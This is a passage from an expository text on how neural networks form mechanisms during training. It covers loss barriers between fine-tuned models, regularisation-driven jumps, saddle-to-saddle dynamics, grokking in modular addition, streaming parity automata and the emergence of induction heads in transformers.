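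Lubana and colleagues also used barriers to change what a network relies on. They started with networks trained on data in which 70% of the pictures had a box, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 2,500 pictures without boxes. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. The barrier term raises the loss on the straight line back to the original network, and the invariance term makes the network's internal values similar for pictures with and without boxes. The table gives the accuracy on four versions of the test pictures.

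| Fine-tuning | No box | Box gives the answer | Box placed at random | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 74.9% | 98.8% | 16.3% | 91.1% |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Connectivity-based | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| Without the barrier term | 75.9% | 90% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| Without the invariance term | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

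A network that ignores the box should do about equally well in the first three columns and score about 10%, the rate for guessing, in the last. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could recognise objects but still followed the box when there was one. Both versions with the barrier term came close to ignoring the box.

These results fit the conjecture. They are informative because fine-tuning could have created a barrier just by reordering units. But a barrier doesn't determine which new mechanism the network acquires. In another dataset, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to the main picture, and networks fine-tuned without the invariance term sometimes learned to avoid the answer the cue suggested. In one case, accuracy fell from 71.3% without a cue to 20.1% with a cue that suggested the correct answer.

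### Two heuristics from one pretrained model

Lubana and colleagues designed their training data to make their networks differ. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked instead for differences that arise by chance. They compared text classifiers fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT, an early language model. For the main tasks, they varied only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

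In one task, MNLI, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't. A classifier that only checks for shared words would accept both. Juneja and colleagues measured reliance on such shortcuts with HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose them. In the part they used most, the two sentences in each pair contain the same words, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

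They took the five classifiers that scored best on these pairs and the five that scored worst. Lines between classifiers in the same group had little or no barrier on ordinary MNLI examples, while lines between classifiers in different groups tended to have large ones.

They sorted all the classifiers using a stricter measure called the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3, rises to 0.45, falls to 0.3 again and ends at 0.5. The line as a whole has no barrier, but the stretch between the two low points has a barrier of 0.15, which is the convexity gap. Grouping classifiers with small gaps between them gave two clusters for each task.

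| Task and measure | Test data | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| | HANS, same words | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (F1) | QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | PAWS-QQP, reordered words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (correlation) | CoLA, familiar sources | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| | CoLA, new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

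The clearest result is on MNLI, where the two clusters scored almost the same on ordinary examples but the larger one scored three times as high on HANS. It still got most of the HANS pairs wrong, so neither cluster reasons reliably on them. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller cluster, of 12 classifiers, mostly treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger one uses shortcuts that depend on grammatical structure.

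The other tasks provide weaker evidence. In the task about questions, scores on ordinary data predicted the barriers better than scores on reordered words did. In the grammar task, the smaller cluster contained only one of the 48 classifiers.

Even in MNLI, the clusters aren't sharply separated. Classifiers in the larger cluster that were closer to the smaller one also behaved slightly more like it. Juneja and colleagues tried reordering the units to align the classifiers but found no better match than the original order, so differences in unit order probably don't explain the barriers.

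The clusters did affect training. As fine-tuning continued on the task about questions, classifiers near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. A barrier can therefore keep gradient descent on one side even when a path leads around it. Juneja and colleagues found such paths between the two MNLI clusters. The loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant along them, but the loss on HANS rose to a peak.

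RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. Barriers between fine-tuned classifiers therefore suggest that the classifiers use different heuristics, but confirming this requires a separate test such as HANS.

### Jumps caused by regularisation

A smooth change in the loss function can also make the best solution jump from one place to another. L2 regularisation adds β times the sum of the squared weights to the error, so a larger β favours smaller weights. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.1 and a sum of 1,000, and another has an error of 0.5 and a sum of 600. The first has the lower total when β is below 0.001 and the second when β is above it, so a slight increase in β past 0.001 moves the minimum from one solution to the other, just as more data can move the posterior between regions.

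In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) raised β in small steps for networks that recognise handwritten digits, retraining at each step. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. The error jumped five times, and the weights' distance from zero jumped at the same points. At each main jump, the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Three networks that started from different weights followed curves so similar that they overlapped on the graph.

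Ersoy and colleagues attribute the jumps to places where the error surface curves downwards, as it does at the top of a hill. The added term can leave a low point on either side of such a place, with a saddle between them. Near the fourth jump, they found that the curvature of the error became negative in at least one direction, as this account predicts.

They then changed the penalty so that it pulled the weights towards another trained network instead of towards zero. They drew four good networks towards a fifth, and the error stayed almost constant, fluctuating by about a hundredth of the error from guessing. The same parameter space thus has abrupt jumps between networks that recognise different digits and paths of nearly constant error between networks that recognise them all.

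The jumps resemble the loss of a subroutine more than the changes between polygons in the toy model of superposition did, since the network stops recognising a whole digit. But Ersoy and colleagues identified these losses from accuracy, which doesn't show whether a separate part of the network disappeared. The jumps are also in where training settles as β changes, and a path between the points before and after a jump would still pass through networks with intermediate behaviour. Ersoy and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer change more gradually, and they leave open how the paths they followed relate to those of ordinary training.

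### Changing the inside while keeping the outputs

In *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*, Raghavan, Tharwat and colleagues (2022) start from one trained network and look for steps that barely change its outputs, instead of choosing both ends of the path in advance. They measure a step's length by how much it changes the outputs on a set of examples. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, a small step d changes the outputs by about J·d, and the step's squared length is |J·d|².

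In the six-weight network, raising v from 1 to 1.01 changes the output for the inputs 3 and 5 by 0.02. Also dividing the second unit's incoming weights by 1.01 cancels the change, so the combined step has length zero. A functionally invariant path consists of many such short steps.

To teach the network a new task along the way, Raghavan and colleagues choose each step d, with its ordinary size fixed, to minimise

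|J·d|² + c·(d·∇L).

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss on the new task, and c sets how much the new task counts. They started with a BERT model that predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews with about 70% accuracy, and trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 92% accuracy on the film reviews but lowered Yelp accuracy to 17%. The functionally invariant path also reached 92% and kept Yelp accuracy at 70%, though it was much longer than the fine-tuning path.

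A network can therefore gain an ability gradually while keeping an old one, which is how Furman imagines gradient descent building up a program. But the length |J·d|² measures only how much the outputs change on the chosen examples. The model could have switched to another method of judging Yelp reviews that gives the same ratings, without changing its accuracy.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that internal changes of this kind can be large. Its method repeatedly uses the local curvature of the loss to find directions that preserve the network's function, then takes a step along them. Applied to recurrent networks trained on a memory task, it produced very different internal representations and dynamics but the same behaviour. In transformers trained to classify ImageNet pictures, the new representations differed more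 from the original network's than did those of independently trained models with other architectures and training objectives.

This is the most direct evidence that one connected low-loss region can contain many internal mechanisms. However, networks with different representations may still run the same program, because they could store the same variables in different forms. Swapping internal values between inputs at several points along such a path could show whether the program changes.

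## When an algorithm forms in small networks

Besides the paths that researchers construct between trained networks, training itself follows a path through parameter space. In a few small networks, we can see when each part of the solution appears during training.

### Two modes that grow from the first step

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a two-layer linear network exactly. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix and the result by another. The task splits into modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a strength s. If a measures how strongly the first layer carries a mode and b how strongly the second layer does, the network reproduces the mode with strength u = ab. The mode adds ½(s − ab)² to the loss, so gradient descent with very small steps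 gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. If they start equal, their product follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The table shows two modes that both start at u = 0.001.

| Time t | Mode with s = 2 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.29 |
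| 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.96 |

Both modes grow from the first step, but the stronger one reaches half its final size at t ≈ 1.90 and the weaker one at t ≈ 3.45, so the network seems to learn them one after the other. By t ≈ 1.90, the weaker mode has already grown from 0.1% to about 4% of its final size.

The only exact boundary, u = 0, doesn't determine when a mode forms, because a mode that starts at zero stays there and one that starts above zero never crosses it. Any other boundary requires choosing a threshold. The weaker mode forms at t ≈ 1.16 if the threshold is 1% of its final size, and at t ≈ 5.75 if it is 99%.

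The choice of threshold matters less when training starts closer to zero. If both modes start at 0.000001, they reach half size at t ≈ 3.63 and t ≈ 6.91, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 1.10 and 2.20 units of time. As the starting value approaches zero, the time before the rise grows without limit while the rise itself takes just as long. The rise therefore takes up a shrinking fraction of the training run, though that fraction never reaches zero for any nonzero starting value.

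The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the modes from interfering. In simulations, networks with small random starting weights stayed close to this solution. A network with tanh units also stayed close, although Saxe and colleagues expected that result to depend on the task.

### From one saddle to the next

When the first mode is complete and the second is still tiny, the network is near a saddle. The slope of the loss there is almost zero, but some directions lead downhill. A training run that passes near several saddles in turn has a loss curve with long plateaus between sudden drops. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

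*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why the same pattern occurs in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It extends Fukumizu and Amari's result that critical points of a small network reappear in larger ones to networks whose units are hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image) or attention heads.

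They also show that training preserves certain kinds of redundancy. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network keeps acting like a smaller one. In a smooth network trained with infinitely small steps, the same argument works backwards in time, so units that start out different can become nearly identical but can't match exactly in finite time. A wide network that seems to use only one unit therefore still has traces of the others.

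Saddle-to-saddle dynamics requires a mechanism that keeps training close to these strata as it leaves each saddle. Zhang and colleagues identify two. In linear networks, the stronger modes in the data grow faster, as in the example above. In networks whose units depend on the square of their incoming weights, small differences in the starting weights become large. In a simple version, dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99. By then, a unit that started at 0.009 has reached only 0.08.

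The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding units barely affects the plateaus in a linear network but shortens them in linear attention, because the largest starting values are then closer together. Giving all the modes the same strength removes the intermediate plateaus in a linear network, which then learns every mode at once. In linear attention, equal strengths only shorten these plateaus.

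*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this picture into a procedure that predicts when each unit becomes active. All the units start dormant, with tiny weights. Each slowly grows while turning towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. The first to reach a fixed size becomes active. The active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant units keep turning and growing in response to it. An active unit can also become dormant again.

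This procedure replaces smooth training with a sequence of events, each at a specific time. Kunin and colleagues proved that it matches gradient descent for one simple class of linear networks as the starting weights shrink to zero, but they have no general proof.

They also applied the theory to a network that adds numbers modulo 20, using 18 hidden units that square their inputs. Each number was represented by a shifted copy of one pattern, a sum of three waves whose Fourier coefficients, which measure amplitude, were 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network learns the waves from largest to smallest, with the loss falling from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. Training closely followed these steps.

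Each step adds a group of units tuned to one frequency, which is a recognisable piece of the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition. This is closer to adding a subroutine than the polygon transitions were. However, the groups formed in a particular order because the waves had unequal amplitudes. In the more common encoding, where each number has its own input, every frequency has the same amplitude, so amplitude can't determine which group forms first. Kunin and colleagues also trained on all 400 pairs, which left no new sums to test whether the network had learned a general rule.

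### Do simpler programs come first?

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is the best evidence for Furman's guess that simpler programs lie along the paths to more complex ones. Training slows down as it passes close to the best one-unit solution on its way to a two-unit solution.

"Simple" here means that a network needs few units, not that it has a short program. Two units might carry out one subroutine, or one unit might contribute to several. The staircase also depends on the training conditions. Large random starting weights put the network far from the strata that act like smaller networks, and the plateaus shrink or disappear. With small starting weights, the units in a tanh network first line up in a single direction, but this doesn't make them act like one unit, so nothing guides training towards the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues think tanh networks probably don't follow the pattern in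 general.

The theory is also less complete for deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, by Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), studies how training escapes the first saddle. Experiments show later plateaus too, but according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving the pattern over a whole training run is an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Zhang and colleagues also leave open which layers of a deep network gain units at each step.

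The optimiser can change the order of learning. Muon, a recent alternative to ordinary gradient descent, makes the directions in each weight update about equally strong. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version called spectral gradient descent. In deep linear networks, this method doesn't pass through the saddles or learn the solution in order of complexity.

In the two-mode example, spectral gradient descent increases a and b at the same constant speed in both modes until each mode is complete. If that speed is 1 and both modes start at u = 0.001, the weaker mode reaches half its final size at t ≈ 0.68 and the stronger one at t ≈ 0.97. The loss and the parameter-function map are the same as before, but the modes are learned in the opposite order.

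This is a problem for part of Furman's argument. He expected the parameter-function map to explain most of what gradient-based training can learn, and the optimiser to affect mainly efficiency. That could still be true of the final solution, but the map alone doesn't determine whether training visits simpler solutions first. An account of which programs are "adjacent" would therefore have to specify how training moves between them.

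In some cases, training even reaches the simpler program last.

### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks could suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data, which is called grokking. Judged by its answers alone, a network that grokked seemed to find the rule by chance after a long period without progress. One early suggestion was that training moved at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reached one that generalised.

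Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used the full training set. The network soon fit the training set, but it took about 10,000 steps to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs. They found that the network had been making progress throughout that time.

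They first worked out how the finished network added, which was by the trigonometric algorithm later called the Clock. It relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. Removing those five reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues then went back to copies of the network from earlier in training and calculated two new losses:

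- **Restricted loss** keeps only the five key frequencies in the network's output scores. It is low when the trigonometric algorithm can find the answers without help from the rest of the network.
- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. It uses only the training examples, and is low when the network can still answer them from memory.

These measures divide training into three phases.

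| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | rises | starts to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | high | continues to fall | drops sharply |

During circuit formation, the network changes how it computes the training sums, though its answers hardly change. Excluded loss rises because the network increasingly depends on the key frequencies for sums it had previously memorized. The algorithm is therefore forming, and contributing to the training answers, thousands of steps before accuracy on new sums jumps.

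The jump happens during cleanup, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, so a part that no longer helps keep the loss low fades away. The memorised part adds misleading scores on sums the network hasn't seen. Since the network picks the answer with the highest score, a gradual change in the balance between the memorised part and the algorithm can change many answers within a short time. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking didn't occur without regularisation.

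*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) repeats this analysis for other group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. The phases came in the same order, and accuracy on new examples again rose during cleanup. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, also grokked.

Both measures depend on knowing the finished algorithm. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Restricted loss can show how the five successful frequencies grew, but not why they succeeded. It would also miss an early version of the algorithm that used different frequencies and later disappeared.

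### Hidden progress on parity

Boaz Barak and colleagues had shown that progress could be hidden in this way in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits that paper with introducing the idea of a progress measure. In their task, sparse parity, the answer depends on whether an unknown subset of the input bits, such as three of 50, contains an odd number of ones.

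Accuracy on this task can stay near 50% for a long time and then rise abruptly. A network that guessed at random which three of the 50 bits matter would show the same pattern. There are 19,600 possible choices, and knowing only two of the right bits gives no advantage because the third can still reverse the answer.

But gradient descent can find the relevant bits without guessing. Barak and colleagues proved that the gradient contains a small signal that distinguishes these bits from the others. Each step amplifies that signal slightly, and it is visible in the movement of the weights before accuracy improves. This result further supports Nanda and colleagues' interpretation of grokking, because here theory predicted the hidden progress without an analysis of the finished network.

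### From a tree to two states

In sparse parity, the input has a fixed length. In streaming parity, a network reads a string of bits one at a time and must report after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd. A program with two states, "even" and "odd", can do this for strings of any length by switching states only when it reads a 1.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on every string of up to ten bits. In successful runs, the network also gave correct answers for much longer strings, and they tested it on lengths of up to 10,000.

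To find out what program the network was running, they extracted a finite automaton, a machine with a list of states and a rule for moving between them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on each string and record its hidden values at the end. Each set of values is a state.
2. Treat two states as the same if they are closer together than a small cutoff, here 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden values.
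3. Feed in another bit from each state to find out which state comes next.
4. Record the network's output in each state.

They repeated this throughout training. The network began with few states because its small starting weights gave every string similar hidden values. The states then spread into a tree with a separate branch for each string. A complete tree for strings of up to ten bits has 2,047 states, including the starting one. It works like a lookup table, so it has no answers for longer strings.

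When the training loss reached zero, branches began to merge. After enough had merged, every transition led to a state that already existed, so the automaton was finite. At that point, errors fell suddenly on longer strings of every length tested. Unlike the networks in the grokking experiments, this network had no weight decay or other regularisation.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the smoothness of the network. Suppose two strings need the same answer, and the network is right about only one of them. Because nearby hidden values give similar outputs, moving the second string's hidden values towards the first's reduces the error. If two strings need the same answers after every possible continuation, the theory predicts that the final squared distance between their hidden values is

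max(0, D − κNS).

D is the initial squared distance, N is the number of continuations in the training data, and S measures how strongly the outputs initially respond to the difference between the hidden values. The constant κ compares how quickly the hidden values and the outputs learn. The pair merges if D is less than κNS. This leads to three conditions:

- The strings must need the same answers after every continuation. For example, 1 and 111 can merge, but 1 and 11 can't. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition.
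- The strings must be long enough, because small starting weights bring the hidden values of long strings closer together.
- There must be enough training data, and the starting weights must be small enough.

The last condition produces a sharp transition. When van Rossem and Saxe increased the amount of training data or reduced the starting weights, accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from 50% to 100%. Every network fitted its training data, but only those on the 100% side of the transition formed a finite automaton, while the others kept the tree. Like the boundary between the Clock and the Pizza, this transition separates settings chosen before training.

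The point in a training run at which the automaton becomes finite depends on the cutoff for treating two states as the same. In the theory, the distance between two merging states shrinks exponentially, so it never reaches zero. Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between hidden values increased throughout training, so the mergers can't be explained by all the hidden values moving closer together.

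The finished automaton still had many redundant states, which a standard algorithm merged to produce the two-state program. This program is an exact label that doesn't require choosing a set of basic steps. But it identifies only the function the network computes, because every network that solves the task at all lengths reduces to the same two states, whatever method it uses. The larger automaton preserves more of the network's method, but it depends on the cutoff.

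The result also held for networks with tanh units and for tasks based on random automata with up to seven states. It applied less well to transformers. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe saw states spread out and then merge in the attention weights, but not clearly in the hidden values.

Both grokking and streaming parity reverse the order that Furman proposed, because the network first finds a large lookup table and then replaces it with a compact rule. In streaming parity, the tree may even help, since the network builds the final states by merging the tree's branches. Furman's guess could still be right if "simpler" meant easier for gradient descent to reach, but then it would imply little about the program's length or structure.

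### Four dates for one subroutine

Statements about when a network acquired a subroutine can refer to at least four different dates:

- **First measurable trace:** the part becomes distinguishable from the network's random starting weights.
- **First causal effect:** removing or changing the part affects the network's answers or its loss.
- **Dominance:** the new part, not the old solution, determines most of the answers.
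- **Removal of the old solution:** the network no longer contains a working copy of what it used before.

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the dates are thousands of steps apart.

| Date | Evidence | Approximate step |
|---|---|---|
| First measurable trace | The key frequencies stand out from the rest | no later than 1,400 |
| First causal effect | Removing them begins to harm the training answers | 1,400 |
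| Dominance | The network gets most new sums right | 10,000 |
| Removal of the old solution | Cleanup ends | 14,000 |

The first date depends more than the others on how it is measured. Random starting weights already contain a little of every frequency, so the date is set by when the five key frequencies exceed that background. The table gives only an upper limit for this date, because the key frequencies must be present before they can have an effect.

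The key frequencies begin to have a causal effect at different times for training sums and new sums. Removing them starts to harm performance on training sums at about step 1,400, when excluded loss begins to rise. The network is still close to guessing on new sums at that point, so removing the frequencies can do little harm there. Restricted loss gives a later sign that the algorithm can produce correct answers by itself.

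Dominance also depends on the inputs. On training sums, the algorithm could take over while the memorised answers are still available, without changing the network's accuracy. On new sums, the takeover appears as a sudden rise in accuracy. Most people mean this rise when they say that the network "grokked", but the algorithm began to form long before it.

The four dates suit grokking because the old and new solutions exist side by side. The linear network has no old solution to replace, so only the first two dates apply. Each mode affects the output from the first step, so both dates depend on how small an effect we can detect. In streaming parity, the old solution turns into the new one as the branches of the tree become the states of the automaton, so dominance and removal aren't separate events.

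Even in grokking, an algorithm can start to form shortly before the network starts to generalize. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers have the same parity. When they adapted restricted loss to this task, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the loss on new examples did.

They also looked for earlier changes with a method that doesn't require knowing the finished algorithm. At many points on the plateau, they briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, then returned it to normal and recorded when the network generalised. In one run, the network had learned all its training examples by epoch 375 but didn't reach 95% accuracy on new ones until epoch 9,625.

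Before about epoch 5,000, a brief change in weight decay could make the network generalise earlier or later, with no consistent relationship to the size or direction of the change. Over the next 500 epochs, stronger increases began to bring generalisation forward and stronger decreases began to delay it, while accuracy on new examples was still at chance. The overall size of the weights stayed nearly constant on the plateau, so gradual shrinkage probably doesn't explain this shift in the network's response.

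Lin and Wang compared each altered run with the original at the point where both first reached the same accuracy. Early changes in weight decay led to solutions separated from the original by a loss barrier. From about epoch 5,000, the barriers fell rapidly towards zero. Later changes still affected when the network generalised, but no longer led to solutions separated from the original by a barrier.

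This suggests that training had largely settled on a solution thousands of epochs before the mechanism became detectable in restricted loss. None of the four dates marks when this happened, because each depends on what the network contains at a given time, not on where training will take it. The evidence that training settles on a solution at a single time is weaker in modular addition, where the barriers were already low well before changes in weight decay began to have ordered effects.

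## When mechanisms form in language models

Nanda and colleagues could track how a network learned addition during training because they had already worked out the algorithm the trained network used. A language model learns many things at once from ordinary text, and nobody has a full list of its mechanisms, so researchers can tell when a mechanism formed only for the few they know how to recognise. They know most about the induction head, which helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

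### An induction head on a repeated string

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a model has received the tokens A B C A B and must predict the next one. If the pattern repeats, the answer is C.

A transformer can find this answer with two attention heads, the parts that move information between positions. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far, and takes information mainly from positions whose keys match the query.

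1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The position of the first C now also records that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second B matches the keys of positions that follow a B. The first C is the only one.
3. The induction head copies C from that position to the output, which raises C's score.

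These steps work for any tokens, including strings the model has never seen. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for them, because the second step uses the result of the first.

Researchers have moved this circuit from one network to another. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) studied models with 127 million parameters that had some training on English before their main training began. The early training gave these models a head start, and grafting their induction circuit into a randomly initialized network recovered about 80% of it, measured after 30 million words of further training. This is good evidence that the circuit is a separable part, though it includes components in the first layer that feed both kinds of head. The head start had almost disappeared after 300 million words, presumably because networks that began without the circuit had formed their own by then.

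### A jump early in training

The claim that induction heads form in a short window of training comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, which they defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) to about 0.4 nats as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed nearly constant.

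Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer models. Individual predictions also changed in the way induction heads would change them. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

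Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning by changing the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous position. This change lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

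The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only 15 snapshots of each training run. They also point out that models might learn a general ability to combine layers at this stage, which would make several mechanisms possible at once. The constant score afterwards doesn't show that the mechanisms behind it stay the same.

### Three parts behind one jump

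In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the jump is sudden. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for handwritten characters and the answer is 0. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to read them from the context. At first it learned only to pick one of the two labels present, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, the loss suddenly dropped almost to zero.

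They then repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped, meaning they supplied the correct internal values for those parts from the first step, so the network had to learn only the rest.

| Parts supplied | Parts left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
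| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from the interaction of three parts that each learn smoothly in isolation. This happens in a simplified version of their mathematical model, where the output is the product abc, the target is 1, and gradient descent with tiny steps minimises ½(1 − abc)². All three numbers start at 0.1 and grow slowly at first, like the weights in the two-layer linear network. The product starts at 0.001 and reaches 0.1 at t ≈ 8.0 and 0.9 at t ≈ 10.0. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, a rises from 0.1 to 0.9 by t ≈ 2.2, with no plateau.

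The parts also explain changes in when the jump happens. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump. The jump therefore marks when the slowest combination of parts formed, and some of those parts may have begun to develop much earlier.

Even in this small network, several of the eight second-layer heads acted as induction heads, so there was no single head whose formation could be dated. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and keeping it while removing the other seven also left accuracy at about 98%. Testing one head at a time would therefore be misleading, as it was for the two routes to XOR.

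Two other results support a gradual build-up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that training a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional part of parameter space. In the experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head, and the time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples most influenced the induction heads in a language model. Induction scores jumped, but the influential examples were spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in part of the window.

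### Stages in the learning coefficient

Clamping works only when researchers know the parts in advance. Without that knowledge, they can look for changes by estimating the local learning coefficient, which is lower at more degenerate points. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a stage boundary wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

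| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | None found |

The procedure is automatic after someone chooses the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the slope that counts as level. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the stage boundaries depend on these choices. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, but the last stage split further in three of them. A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to do linear regression from examples in its context and also went through five stages. Ordinary measures of curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries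 between its stages.

The match between stages and mechanisms is informative because the stage boundaries were set using the learning coefficient rather than the model's behaviour. But no boundary separates networks with an induction circuit from networks without one. The circuit's heads begin to interact in stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs show it, and the circuit develops across stages 3 and 4. The learning coefficient also falls during stage 3, which still needs an explanation because complexity increases in both saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the usual examples of Bayesian transitions.

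In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to each of the same model's 16 heads by varying only that head's weights. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. Grouping the heads by curve shape gave the same groups as classifying them by function, for example as previous-token heads or induction heads.

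Some heads changed function during training. At step 8,500, removing one first-layer head made the model worse at predicting certain common token sequences. By the end of training, removing it made the model worse at matching brackets instead. Wang and colleagues ran further ablations and found that the head had begun to pass information to a second-layer head that matches nested brackets. The heads that later became induction heads had also helped to predict simple sequences earlier in training. A head's position in the network is therefore not enough to identify a subroutine throughout training, because the same weights can be part of different subroutines at different times.

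### Which tokens a head affects

Later work connects each head to particular tokens using susceptibilities, which Garrett Baker and others introduced in 2025. A susceptibility compares two effects of varying one head's weights around their trained values: the change in the model's overall loss and the change in its loss on a given token relative to the average. The susceptibility is negative if variations that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on that token even more. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token.

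In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated these values for the 3-million-parameter model, giving each token in its context a list of 16 numbers. They then drew maps that place tokens with similar lists close together. At step 900, different kinds of tokens were mostly mixed. They separated rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, and tokens that continue a repeated pattern later moved apart from the rest as the induction circuit formed. The maps also showed a group of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, that earlier studies of the model had missed. The overall layout was similar in four training runs.

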